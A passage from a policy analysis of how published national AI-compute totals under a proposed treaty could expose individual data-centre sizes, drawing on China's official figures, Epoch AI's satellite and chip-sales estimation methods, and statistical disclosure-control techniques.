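A facility that grows between rounds can still be exposed. Facility 2's expansion of 120 can be treated as a separate contributor that was absent in round 1 and present in round 2, while its original 300 took part in both. All the other contributors are the same, so the change between the two totals reveals the full size of the expansion.

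A growing site's protection therefore depends on how many other sites change in the same quarter. If one other site changes by a similarly uncertain amount, the study's formula for a single run gives a loss of 0.5 bits, which narrows the rival's margin of error by 29 per cent. If four others do, the loss is 0.16 bits and the margin narrows by 11 per cent. Retirements at other sites protect it as much as expansions do, because a rival who can't estimate them is just as uncertain about the rest of the change.

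These figures are too optimistic for a country where one site is much larger than the rest. The 2024 revision lets participants' figures vary by different amounts, but its worked examples cover groups that differ by only 10 per cent. If one campus's size is ten times as uncertain as that of each of ten others, the revision's formula implies that a single total reveals 1.7 bits about the dominant campus, compared with 0.069 bits when all eleven are equally uncertain. Those 1.7 bits narrow a rival's margin of error by 70 per cent.

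Entropy doesn't distinguish between the leading digit of a salary and the last one. The paper acknowledges this objection and replies that the worst case it examined discloses only about 0.7 bits. That is reassuring for salaries, but the analysis leaves out full overlap, which is the usual case for data centres.

### More published figures, more equations

Each published total is an equation in which each facility's compute is an unknown. State A's first declaration gives its rivals one equation with ten unknowns. Rivals can work out one facility's exact figure with fewer than ten equations if they can combine the totals so that every other facility cancels out. States may publish totals that allow this without meaning to.

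A state that corrects its mistakes would reveal more than one that leaves them alone. Suppose State A left Facility 9 out of its first declaration by mistake, published a total of 1,960, and later corrected it to 2,000. Both totals are for the same date, so nothing was built or retired between them, and the difference of 40 is exactly Facility 9's size.

A change in definitions, such as MIRI's added memory threshold, can also reveal a single cluster's capacity. If State A recalculated an old total under the new rule to make it comparable with later ones, the difference between the original and recalculated totals would be the combined capacity of the newly included clusters. If there were only one, the difference would be its capacity.

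Converting the same chips into H100-equivalents in two ways, by 16-bit speed as in the MIRI draft and by 8-bit speed as Epoch AI does, also produces two equations. Suppose State A owned only H100s and one newer model, which counted for 1.5 times as many H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed as by 16-bit speed. If State A published totals of 2,000 by 16-bit speed and 2,300 by 8-bit speed, the extra 300 would be half of the newer model's 16-bit total. A rival could conclude that State A had 1,400 H100s and 600 H100-equivalents of the newer model, measured by 16-bit speed.

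An agreement might require separate totals by chip type, because newer chips matter more for a breakout. In round 4, this would undo the protection State A got from retiring chips. If the 70 added at Facility 3 were new chips and the 50 retired at Facility 4 were old ones, the total for new chips would rise by 70 and the total for old chips would fall by 50, and each change would again expose a single site.

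When totals overlap, a subtotal meant to describe only large sites can reveal the capacity of a small one. Suppose that State A also published a subtotal for facilities that hold more than 100. In round 3 this covers five sites with a combined 1,840. In round 4 Facility 4 shrinks from 150 to 100 and drops out, while Facility 3 grows, so the subtotal falls to 1,760. A rival can subtract each subtotal from the national total to get the capacity of the small sites, which rises from 340 to 440. The other small sites have not changed, so the increase of 100 is the capacity Facility 4 still holds.

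### China's published totals

China already publishes national totals for what it calls intelligent computing capacity, though no treaty requires it to. The totals are in EFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second). Under the MIRI treaty's definition, one EFLOPS on 16-bit numbers is about 1,010 H100-equivalents.

China's National Data Administration counted 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 (Global Times, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then announced 1,882 EFLOPS for the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026) and 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June (CCTV News, *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots*, 2026).

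*截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*, a Xinhua report by 高 and 向 (2026), gives the data administration's figure for the end of July as 2,450 EFLOPS. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, another Xinhua report, by 周 and 赵 (2026), gives the newest figure, the ministry's 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September.

| End of | Publisher | Total (EFLOPS) | Change since previous figure | Change since same publisher's previous figure |
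|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Data administration | 1,590 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Ministry | 1,882 | +292 | – |
| June 2026 | Ministry | 2,185 | +303 | +303 |
| July 2026 | Data administration | 2,450 | +265 | +860 |
| September 2026 | Ministry | 2,592 | +142 | +407 |

A rival who read the five totals as a single series would see growth of 265 EFLOPS in July, followed by 142 in August and September together. Since 265 EFLOPS is about 268,000 H100-equivalents, the rival might start looking for an enormous campus that opened in July. The ministry's figures show no such jump because they cover the whole quarter, in which capacity grew by 407 EFLOPS, or about 136 a month.

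The two publishers may well count different things. If the ministry's total grew evenly over the quarter, it was about 2,321 at the end of July, 129 below the data administration's figure. The same assumption gives a similar gap for December. 周 and 赵 report that the September total was 146 per cent higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 for September 2025. The midpoint between that and the ministry's March figure is 1,468, which is 122 below the data administration's December figure.

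Two gaps of nearly the same size suggest that the data administration includes some capacity that the ministry leaves out. Number formats probably don't explain the gaps, since 高 and 向 give the July total for 16-bit numbers, and *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) does the same for June. But two real surges in capacity, one late in 2025 and the other in July, would produce the same figures. Totals from both bodies for the same date would show how much their counts differ, but so far they have not published any.

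The changes within the ministry's series are more reliable, provided that it has kept the same definition. They show that China added at least 303 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2026 and at least 407 in the third, and more if it retired any capacity. If it retired nothing, no single site grew by more than those amounts, about 306,000 and 411,000 H100-equivalents. These limits are very loose because many sites probably contributed to each change. Global Times reported that a national platform was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025.

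The number of large clusters seems to help narrow this down. Global Times reports that China had built 42 large intelligent computing clusters by the end of 2025, and CCTV News reports 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each by the end of June. Over the same six months, the published total rose by 595 EFLOPS. If the ten additional clusters accounted for all of that growth, they would average about 60 EFLOPS each, or 60,000 H100-equivalents.

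That average could be far from the truth. Ten new clusters with 10,000 cards each would supply only 99 EFLOPS if the cards were as fast as H100s, a sixth of the increase. The rest could have come from existing clusters or smaller sites. A site that grew from 9,900 cards to 10,100 would also raise the count while adding almost nothing to the total. The comparison again mixes publishers, since the 42 comes from the data administration's report and the 52 from the ministry. Global Times doesn't say how large a cluster had to be to count among the 42, so some of the increase may come from a change in definition.

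The July announcement also contains overlapping totals. 高 and 向 report that eight national computing hubs and three related zones held over 85 per cent of the 2,450 EFLOPS, and that a national monitoring platform covered 1,450 EFLOPS. Less than 368 EFLOPS was therefore outside the hubs and zones, so at least 1,082 EFLOPS of the monitored capacity was inside them. The hubs and zones held more than 2,082 EFLOPS in total, so more than 632 EFLOPS of their capacity was unmonitored.

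These figures do not identify a facility, but if China published exact figures every quarter, the small remainder outside the hubs would be a good place to look for one. A new site there with 100,000 cards as fast as H100s would add 99 EFLOPS, more than a quarter of the July remainder.

The rival can also use year-on-year percentages to calculate earlier totals. 周 and 唐 report growth of 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, which implies a total of about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025. The total for September 2025 was 1,054, so capacity grew by about 265 in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 407 in the same quarter of 2026. Because the percentages are rounded, the 265 could be off by up to about 4. The percentages also show how quickly the stock is coming to consist of capacity that a series of declarations would have covered from the start. If the ministry's definition has not changed, at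 least 59 per cent of the capacity it counted in September 2026 had been added within the previous year.

Changes in China's published totals may become easier to interpret as its clusters grow. According to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), the ministry aims for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 and plans some clusters with 100,000 or more cards. Reaching the target by the end of that year would require adding an average of about 424 EFLOPS a quarter. One 100,000-card cluster would account for 23 per cent of an average quarter's growth if its cards were as fast as H100s, and 93 per cent if they were four times as fast.

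## Combining totals with satellite, permit and chip-sales estimates

A rival can combine State A's published totals with estimates from satellite images, building permits and chip sales to work out which site caused a change in the total. Governments keep their own estimates secret, but Epoch AI publishes its methods and errors. Its work shows roughly what an outsider can learn from commercial satellite images and public documents, and an intelligence agency with its own satellites should do at least as well.

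### From a cooling tower to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres explains how its analysts find sites and estimate their size. They follow company announcements, news reports and social media, then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of newly cleared land there and recognised the buildings on it from their resemblance to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling units with fans on its roof or along its walls, rows of backup generators and usually a substation nearby.

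The cooling units indicate how much power the computers inside can use, because the electricity they consume turns into heat that the building has to get rid of. The analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these features into cooling capacity. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The analysts then calculate the IT power, which is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

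IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

Next the analysts need the type of chip. Companies sometimes disclose it. Otherwise, the analysts look at which chips the owner was buying about a quarter before the building opened, so they assume that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s. This gives them the number of chips:

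number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, and the IT overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment in the building. Finally, to get H100-equivalents, the analysts multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers and divide by the H100's speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second.

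Misidentifying the chips in a building can distort a compute estimate more than an error in the power figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power, while a chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 servers needs about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore hold about 69,000 H100-equivalents if it is filled with H100s, or about 121,000 if it is filled with GB200 servers.

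### Errors and coverage

Depending on how the operator runs the equipment, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts from specifications alone. In practice, where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data. Its further analysis suggests that 80 per cent of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

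Power estimates are somewhat uncertain even for a well-documented site. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six estimates of the power of each building, from sources that included direct reports and their own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts chose 147 as the most trustworthy.

They have also made much larger mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected only because it was unrealistic for a building of that size. Their model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious outdoor fans but can house tens of thousands of chips.

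On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. In September Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page had put the figure at 44 per cent, across 86 sites. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total. At its two ends, the missing compute would be more than twice what the database lists or about a quarter of it. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where local governments often post permits online, and many sites below 100 megawatts are missing.

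### From chip sales to owners

Chip sales give a second estimate that doesn't depend on finding buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. Nvidia has disclosed that through October 2025 it shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. The analysts raised some of their Hopper prices partly because of these figures, yet their model still gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. It is 15 per cent too low on Blackwell but only 2 per cent too low on the two generations combined, because its Hopper estimate is too high.

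Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 chips, based largely on satellite images of two campuses and guesses about what share of Amazon's chips they held. Amazon then announced that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8. The announcement also limits the estimates for the two campuses. Their 90 per cent intervals ran up to 1 million and 540,000 chips, but the campuses can't both be at the top of their ranges, because together they would exceed Amazon's total.

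Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners divides Nvidia's chips among buyers by combining financial analysts' estimates with the buyers' capital spending and Nvidia's statements about its largest customers. Nvidia said that its five largest cloud customers accounted for slightly over 50 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. The estimates for the five added up to more than that, so Epoch AI reduced them all until they came to 53 per cent. A rival could similarly adjust its estimates of State A's facilities to fit a published total.

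Rivals can also estimate chip numbers from a total published in megawatts. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud services gave 1.64 million. A treaty that counted megawatts to avoid revealing chip numbers would therefore conceal little from a rival that knew which chips a state was buying.

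Sales figures are weaker evidence of where chips are. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that owns them, which may have installed them in another country or rented them to someone else. Checking a cap on the compute within a state's borders would also require site estimates.

### What an exact total adds

Suppose a rival has an outside estimate for each of State A's ten facilities in round 1, with errors like those of Epoch AI's power estimates. If the errors are normally distributed, 80 per cent of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations. A factor of 1.4 is 0.336 on a natural logarithmic scale, so the standard deviation is 0.336/1.28, or about 26 per cent. For Facility 1, with 900, that is about 236. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a high estimate for one site doesn't make a high estimate for another more likely.

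The total gives the rival a second way to estimate Facility 1. It can subtract its estimates of the other nine facilities from 2,000, and the only errors in the result are those nine, which together have a standard deviation of about 120. This is already better than the direct estimate. It would be best to average the two, giving more weight to the more accurate one. If v1 is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the estimate for Facility 1 and V is the variance of the sum of all ten estimates, the variance of the best average is

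v1 × (V − v1) ÷ V = v1 − v1²/V

Here v1 is about 55,800 and V is about 70,100, so knowing the exact total reduces v1 by 44,400, to 11,400. The square root of 11,400 is 107, so the rival's uncertainty about Facility 1 falls from ±236 to ±107, which is 12 per cent of the facility's size.

The rival would also revise its estimates. Suppose it had put Facility 1 at 720 and the other nine at their true sizes, for a sum of 1,820. The published total is 180 higher. Facility 1 accounts for about 80 per cent of the variance, so the rival would add about 80 per cent of the missing 180 to its estimate for that facility and get 863. It would spread the remaining 37 over the other facilities, which would make those estimates slightly worse.

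The total helps much less with smaller sites. The uncertainty about Facility 2 falls only from ±79 to ±75, because an error there is hard to detect among the much larger errors for Facility 1.

The percentage by which the total reduces uncertainty depends on how capacity is distributed, not on how good the estimates are. If the rival's errors were twice as large, the total would still cut the uncertainty about Facility 1 by 55 per cent. Errors in estimating compute are probably larger than 26 per cent, because compute also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI puts its chip counts for data centres within a factor of 1.5, again in 80 per cent of cases. At that level of error, the uncertainty about Facility 1 would be ±285 without the total and ±129 with it.

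The (*p*,*q*) rule gave a more pessimistic result for a rival that could estimate the smaller sites to within 10 per cent. Epoch AI's estimates are much less accurate, and State A's total would pass the rule if the rival's errors were that large. But the rule adds up the errors as if they were all in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel out, so State A would be less well protected than the result suggests.

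### When every estimate is off by the same factor

A uniform bias in the rival's estimates is more worrying for State A than independent errors. If the rival's method makes every site look 20 per cent smaller than it is, its ten estimates add up to 1,600. When State A publishes the total of 2,000, the rival divides it by 1,600 and multiplies each estimate by the result, 1.25, to get the exact size of all ten facilities.

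Real errors are probably partly independent and partly shared. Operators run similar equipment differently, which makes errors differ from site to site. But every estimate depends on the same assumptions about how much cooling a fan provides, how much power a server needs and which chips a country can buy. The table gives the uncertainty about three facilities, in standard deviations, when errors are independent, when they are fully shared, and when half of the variance comes from an error that all sites share.

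| Facility | True size | Before the total | After, independent errors | After, half shared | After, all shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | ±236 | ±107 | ±95 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | ±79 | ±75 | ±54 | 0 |
| 5 | 120 | ±32 | ±31 | ±23 | 0 |

Shared errors make the most difference for medium-sized and small sites. The total reveals almost nothing about Facility 5 if the errors are independent, but it removes about a quarter of the uncertainty if half of the variance is shared. A state therefore can't judge how much its total will reveal just by knowing the sizes of its facilities. It would also need to know how its rivals make their estimates, which they won't disclose.

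Shared errors also affect comparisons between companies. Epoch AI warns that the estimated ranges for two companies may overlap even when it is fairly clear which one owns more. Part of each range comes from uncertainty about Nvidia's total chip sales, and an error in that total would move both companies' figures in the same direction. If the total were known, the ranges might not overlap.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

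Outsiders can also study sites in countries that post few permits online. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI sites in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips, and estimated 286 megawatts of IT power for the four finished buildings in the other two.

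They concluded that three of the four buildings were operating, because some satellite images showed coloured "ghosts" around the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning, and one showed what looked like water vapour above a tower. They estimated the chips inside from Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s, so the campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

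The 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. The images can't show how full the racks are, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) multiplies the capacity of the buildings by an occupancy rate of about 76 per cent, reported for the whole Horinger New Area. If Huawei's racks are fuller than the area's average, the estimate is too low.

The dates in these estimates are more precise than the sizes. Epoch AI lists 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and projects 104,000 for late December, partly because a local government announced that it had completed the paperwork for the fourth building. A rival could use such a record to match changes in a published total to particular buildings. Some matches would be unclear. The third building began operating between images taken in May and August, so these images alone don't show whether it started in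 the second quarter or the third, though a government could take pictures more often.

We learn little about Horinger from China's total, because the campus holds only about 3 per cent of the country's compute. If China's compute were spread over 32 sites of that size, and the errors in the site estimates were independent, knowing the exact total would narrow the uncertainty about each site by less than 2 per cent.

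In State A, a dated record would be much more useful. Suppose the rival's method puts Facility 2 at 240 in round 1 and 336 in round 2, and its images show no change anywhere else. The method implies an expansion of 96, but the total rises by 120, so the rival learns that its estimate of the expansion is 20 per cent too low. If its estimate for the older buildings is too low by the same proportion, Facility 2 now holds 420, which is the correct figure. Differencing the totals alone would have revealed only the increase of 120. Assuming the same error is reasonable for identical buildings with the same chips, like some of those at Horinger, but poor if the new building has a newer generation of chips. If the rival does learn Facility 2's exact size, its uncertainty about Facility 1 falls from ±107 to ±84.

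### China's official total and the outside count

The latest official total for China's intelligent computing capacity is the 2,592 EFLOPS that 周 and 赵 reported for the end of September 2026. To compare it with outside estimates, a rival has to convert it to H100-equivalents, and a mistake in the conversion could double or halve the result. The official series measures speed on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 is twice as fast. Dividing the official total by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, while dividing it by the 8-bit speed would wrongly give 1.3 million. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 910C is also about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so converting 910Cs to H100-equivalents gives about the same number in either format, provided that both chips' speeds are measured in the same one.

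Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, measured by computing power. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's total was a little over 1 million. For the same date, 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, gives an official total of 1,590 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, about 0.6 million more than Epoch AI's estimate.

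Smuggling could explain the difference, because the count leaves out chips that entered China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of these chips in two ways. The first uses indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, and gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second uses reports on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each sells, and gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

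Adding 660,000 to the count gives about 1.7 million, close to the official 1.6 million, though the match may be partly luck. Epoch AI also describes 660,000 as roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total nearer 2 million. The official figure may omit smuggled chips, since their owners have reason not to report them, and it may include Chinese brands that the count omits. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, would add only about 35,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate sales for some others.

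If the official total does include smuggled chips, it would set a lower upper limit on smuggling than either method could. If China has 1.6 million chips in all and at least 1 million came through legal channels, the top of the interval for smuggled chips would fall from 1.6 million to about 0.6 million. China would have disclosed the approximate size of the illegal trade without mentioning smuggling.

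A rival can also subtract one chipmaker's estimated sales from the official total. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips by the end of March 2026. A 910B is worth about 0.32 H100s at its most commonly quoted speed, so the two models come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. The official total for that date, 1,882 EFLOPS according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph, is 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips would therefore make up at most about 46 per cent of it, and less if some had not yet been installed in data centres. At least a million H100-equivalents must have come from Nvidia and other makers, which helps a government judge how far its export controls have worked.

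### What is already public

The location, owner and opening date of a large campus are already hard to keep secret, so a government gives away little about them by publishing a total. Epoch AI publishes dated estimates for dozens of sites, often naming the owner and the main user. For the Abilene campus, it lists about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 that December and 510,000 in May 2026. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) advertises a commercial database with more than 1,000 Chinese data centres, the companies that rent space in each and quarterly delivery schedules to 2032.

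Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. An official total settles such disagreements. It can also correct an assumption that affects every site, such as how full the racks are, which more satellite images of the same roofs would not do. In State A, publishing the total cuts the uncertainty about Facility 1 by more than half, even though the rival already knows its location and rough size.

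The objection is more persuasive for some countries than others. China publishes a national total, but outsiders have estimated relatively few of its sites. The United States has many well-documented sites, but The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* notes that it has no single national figure. If the errors in the site estimates were independent, a US total would probably do little to improve the estimate for any one site, because the country has so many large sites. But outsiders use the same methods for all of them, and a total could correct any error that those methods share.

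### Sites that outsiders have missed

When a total is higher than the sum of the outside estimates, the difference may point to an undiscovered site or only to gaps in the outside list. The Star reports that China's 1,882 EFLOPS is more than 6,000 times the capacity of the Chinese machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Part of the gap exists because the ranking uses a more demanding type of calculation, in which 1,882 EFLOPS would be only 120 to 230. Even after that adjustment, the official total would be several hundred times higher. But China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines to the ranking, so the comparison doesn't help locate them.

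A rival with a good list of facilities can learn more. Suppose it has estimated all of State A's facilities in round 1 except Facility 3, which it doesn't know about. Its estimates add up to about 1,750, and the published total is 2,000. The gap of 250 could be a hidden site, but it could easily be estimation error, because the combined error in the nine estimates has a standard deviation of 257. Most of that error comes from Facility 1. If the rival learned Facility 1's size from a leak or a company announcement, the standard deviation would fall to about 100, and the gap would then be a strong sign that a facility was missing from its list.

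Hidden sites that open after the first declaration are easier to detect. When Facility 11 opens in round 3, differencing gives its exact size, even if the rival's estimates of the older sites are poor. If the rival's images show no new building or cooling equipment at any known site, the rival can conclude that State A has added that much compute either at a site the rival hasn't found or by putting new chips into an old building.

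This works only if State A includes its hidden sites in the total. Omitting a site would leave no gap for rivals to notice, so a published total exposes secret sites only when the state declares them honestly. The rival could check whether the declared total is lower than the sum of its estimates for the sites it can see. With independent errors, that sum is uncertain by ±265, so State A could omit Facility 2 and its 300 without arousing much suspicion. Shared errors are worse because a false total could lead the rival to revise accurate estimates. If State A declared 1,600 instead of 2,000, those estimates would look 25 per cent too high, and a rival that trusted the total would reduce all of them, lowering its figure for Facility 1 from 900 to 720.

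## Publishing less: suppression, rounding, delay and yes-or-no answers

State A could make its rivals' calculations harder by publishing less than an exact total every quarter. Statistical offices have long done this with figures that could reveal confidential information, mostly without adding random noise. Their methods suit a compute treaty less well, because a verifier needs the same figure that a state would want to obscure.

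### Suppression

When a figure in a table fails a test such as the *p*% rule, the office normally withholds it. Statisticians call this primary suppression, and it is rarely enough. In an example from *Magnitude tabular data*, an office withholds the production figure for one of a sector's three subsectors but publishes the other two, 47,600 and 8,002, and the sector's total, 56,600. Anyone can subtract the two published figures from the total to get the withheld one, 998. The office therefore also has to withhold at least one figure that isn't sensitive, which is called secondary suppression.

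Readers can still work out a range, called the feasibility interval, for each withheld figure. In another of the handbook's tables, the office has withheld four figures, marked here *a* to *d*, none of which can be negative.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | *a* | *b* | 7 |
| Row 2 | *c* | *d* | 3 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | 9 | 7 | 16 |

In column 1, *a* and *c* add up to 6, so *a* is at most 6. In row 2, *c* and *d* add up to 3, so *c* is at most 3 and *a* is at least 3. The feasibility interval for *a* therefore runs from 3 to 6. If *b* came from a single company, that company could subtract its own figure from 7 and get *a* exactly.

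The office has to decide whether such an interval is wide enough. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* (Castro, 2009) gives an example where the secret figure is 40 and readers must not be able to rule out anything between 30 and 50. Withholding three more figures leaves an interval of 20 to 68, which is wide enough.

Poorly chosen secondary suppressions can leave the withheld counts easy to work out. In *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, a guide for Ireland's statistics office, Linehan and Dineen imagine a table of 100 coal and uranium mining companies in two regions. The office withholds all the uranium counts and everything about the second region. But the table still shows that 98 of the 100 companies mine coal, and that the first region has 50 companies, 49 of which mine coal. Subtracting reveals that each region has one uranium company.

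Suppression can also remove more than the unsafe figures themselves. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) estimates that protecting one unsafe figure can require suppressing up to three others, and advises offices to consider not supplying a table if they would have to suppress more than 60 per cent of it.

Statisticians accept these losses to preserve the totals. In a compute declaration, cryptography already hides every facility's figure, so only the total is published. If State A suppressed the total in round 3, its rivals would have nothing to compare with the cap. They couldn't even assume that the missing total lay between round 2's 2,120 and round 4's 2,200, since State A could have added chips and then retired them.

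Controlled tabular adjustment, a newer method, also hides individual figures while keeping the totals correct. The office replaces the secret figure with a false one far enough from the true value to protect it, then changes other figures to compensate. In Castro's example, the 40 becomes 35 or 45, three other figures shift by 5, and every total stays the same. If a treaty published only the total, using this method would mean falsifying the total.

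Suppression could still protect subtotals, such as separate figures for new and old chips. But with only two chip types, State A would have to withhold both figures, because anyone could subtract one from the national total to get the other. The Government Analysis Function warns that suppression generally doesn't prevent differencing.

### Merging states

An office can also merge an unsafe category with a larger one. In Castro's example, only one person in a town has a certain profession, so a table of salaries reveals that person's pay. Merging the profession with another puts that person in a group of 21.

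A small state with one large campus could similarly publish a joint total with its neighbours. This would make the campus's size harder to infer, at least for outsiders, but it may not hide new construction. Suppose State A declared jointly with a neighbour whose total stayed at 1,500. The joint totals would be 3,500, 3,620, 3,680 and 3,700, so the changes would still be 120, 60 and 20. The joint total hides State A's changes only if the neighbour builds or retires something in the same quarter.

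The verifier can no longer enforce a national cap. If each of the two states had a cap of 2,200, the verifier could compare the joint total only with 4,400. State A could then grow to 2,900 without the joint total showing a breach. If the joint total did exceed 4,400, nobody outside the pair would know which state was responsible.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one of a verifier's main tasks is to make sure that all new chips end up in monitored facilities. An exact national total helps because the verifier can compare its growth with the chips that manufacturers shipped to that country. With a joint total, the verifier might notice that a shipment was missing without knowing which member had diverted it.

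In March 2020, when the US Federal Reserve wanted banks to borrow from its discount window, it merged loans with securities on the regional Reserve Banks' balance sheets in its weekly report, *Factors Affecting Reserve Balances of Depository Institutions* (2020). According to Truth in Accounting's *They weren’t just running on toilet paper* (2020), analysts had been able to use changes in the separate loans line to infer which district was borrowing heavily.

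The report also stopped showing how much paper currency each Reserve Bank held in its vaults. But Truth in Accounting found the combined figure in the report's last table, where it had dropped by $23 billion in a week. Merging the figures hid regional differences but not the national trend. The Federal Reserve lost no information because it could still see its own accounts, but a treaty that merged figures would hide the separate ones from the verifier.

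### Longer gaps and later publication

If State A declared less often, each change in its total would combine more construction. If it had published only in rounds 1 and 4, its rivals would have seen a single change of 200 that combined four separate changes, none of which would stand out. A rival with dated satellite images could still roughly split up the total change, but would no longer have an exact figure for any one site.

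Longer gaps between declarations give a state more time to cheat. Suppose that State A acquired 100,000 H100-equivalents beyond its cap just after one declaration and got rid of them just before the next. In 90 days, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could complete about 750 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. In nine months, they could complete about 2,250. The verifier could make this riskier for the state by choosing each declaration date at short notice.

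Delay hides information only for a while, so it best suits secrets that matter less over time. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve opened an emergency lending programme. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the Federal Reserve would publish the programme's total lending every week but name the borrowers only a year after the programme ended. By then a bank's past need for a loan should matter less to its depositors.

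A data centre will usually still be there a year later, with much the same capacity, so a delayed total is nearly as useful as a current one to a rival choosing targets. Delay protects companies better, because an expansion plan loses much of its commercial value once the expansion is complete. It also hides a sudden build-up, which is what a verifier most needs to see in time. A treaty could copy the Federal Reserve's split by requiring an immediate statement that a state is under its cap and the exact total a year later. Rivals would still eventually get every total and could subtract successive totals as before.

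### Rounding

Rounding blurs the total while still publishing it on time. The table shows State A's totals rounded to the nearest 100.

| Round | True total | Rounded total | True change | Change in rounded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | – | – |
| 2 | 2,120 | 2,100 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 2,180 | 2,200 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 20 | 0 |

Each rounded total could be off by up to 50 in either direction, so the change between two of them could be off by up to 100. When Facility 11 opens in round 3, rivals can conclude only that State A added between 0 and 200.

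The same error affects the comparison with the cap. A state that holds 2,240 also publishes 2,200 and looks compliant. Its extra 40 would cost about $1.25 billion at the 2025 price and could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. A larger rounding base would hide larger sites but also larger breaches. To hide the opening of a site as big as Facility 1, State A would have to round to something like the nearest 1,000, and a state with 2,400 would then publish 2,000.

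Statistical offices don't have this problem because their figures rarely have to stay under a limit. The Government Analysis Function mentions rounding to bases of 3, 5, 10 and 100. In one of its examples, a wealth survey rounds estimates of the number of households to the nearest 100, which makes little difference for a region with over a million.

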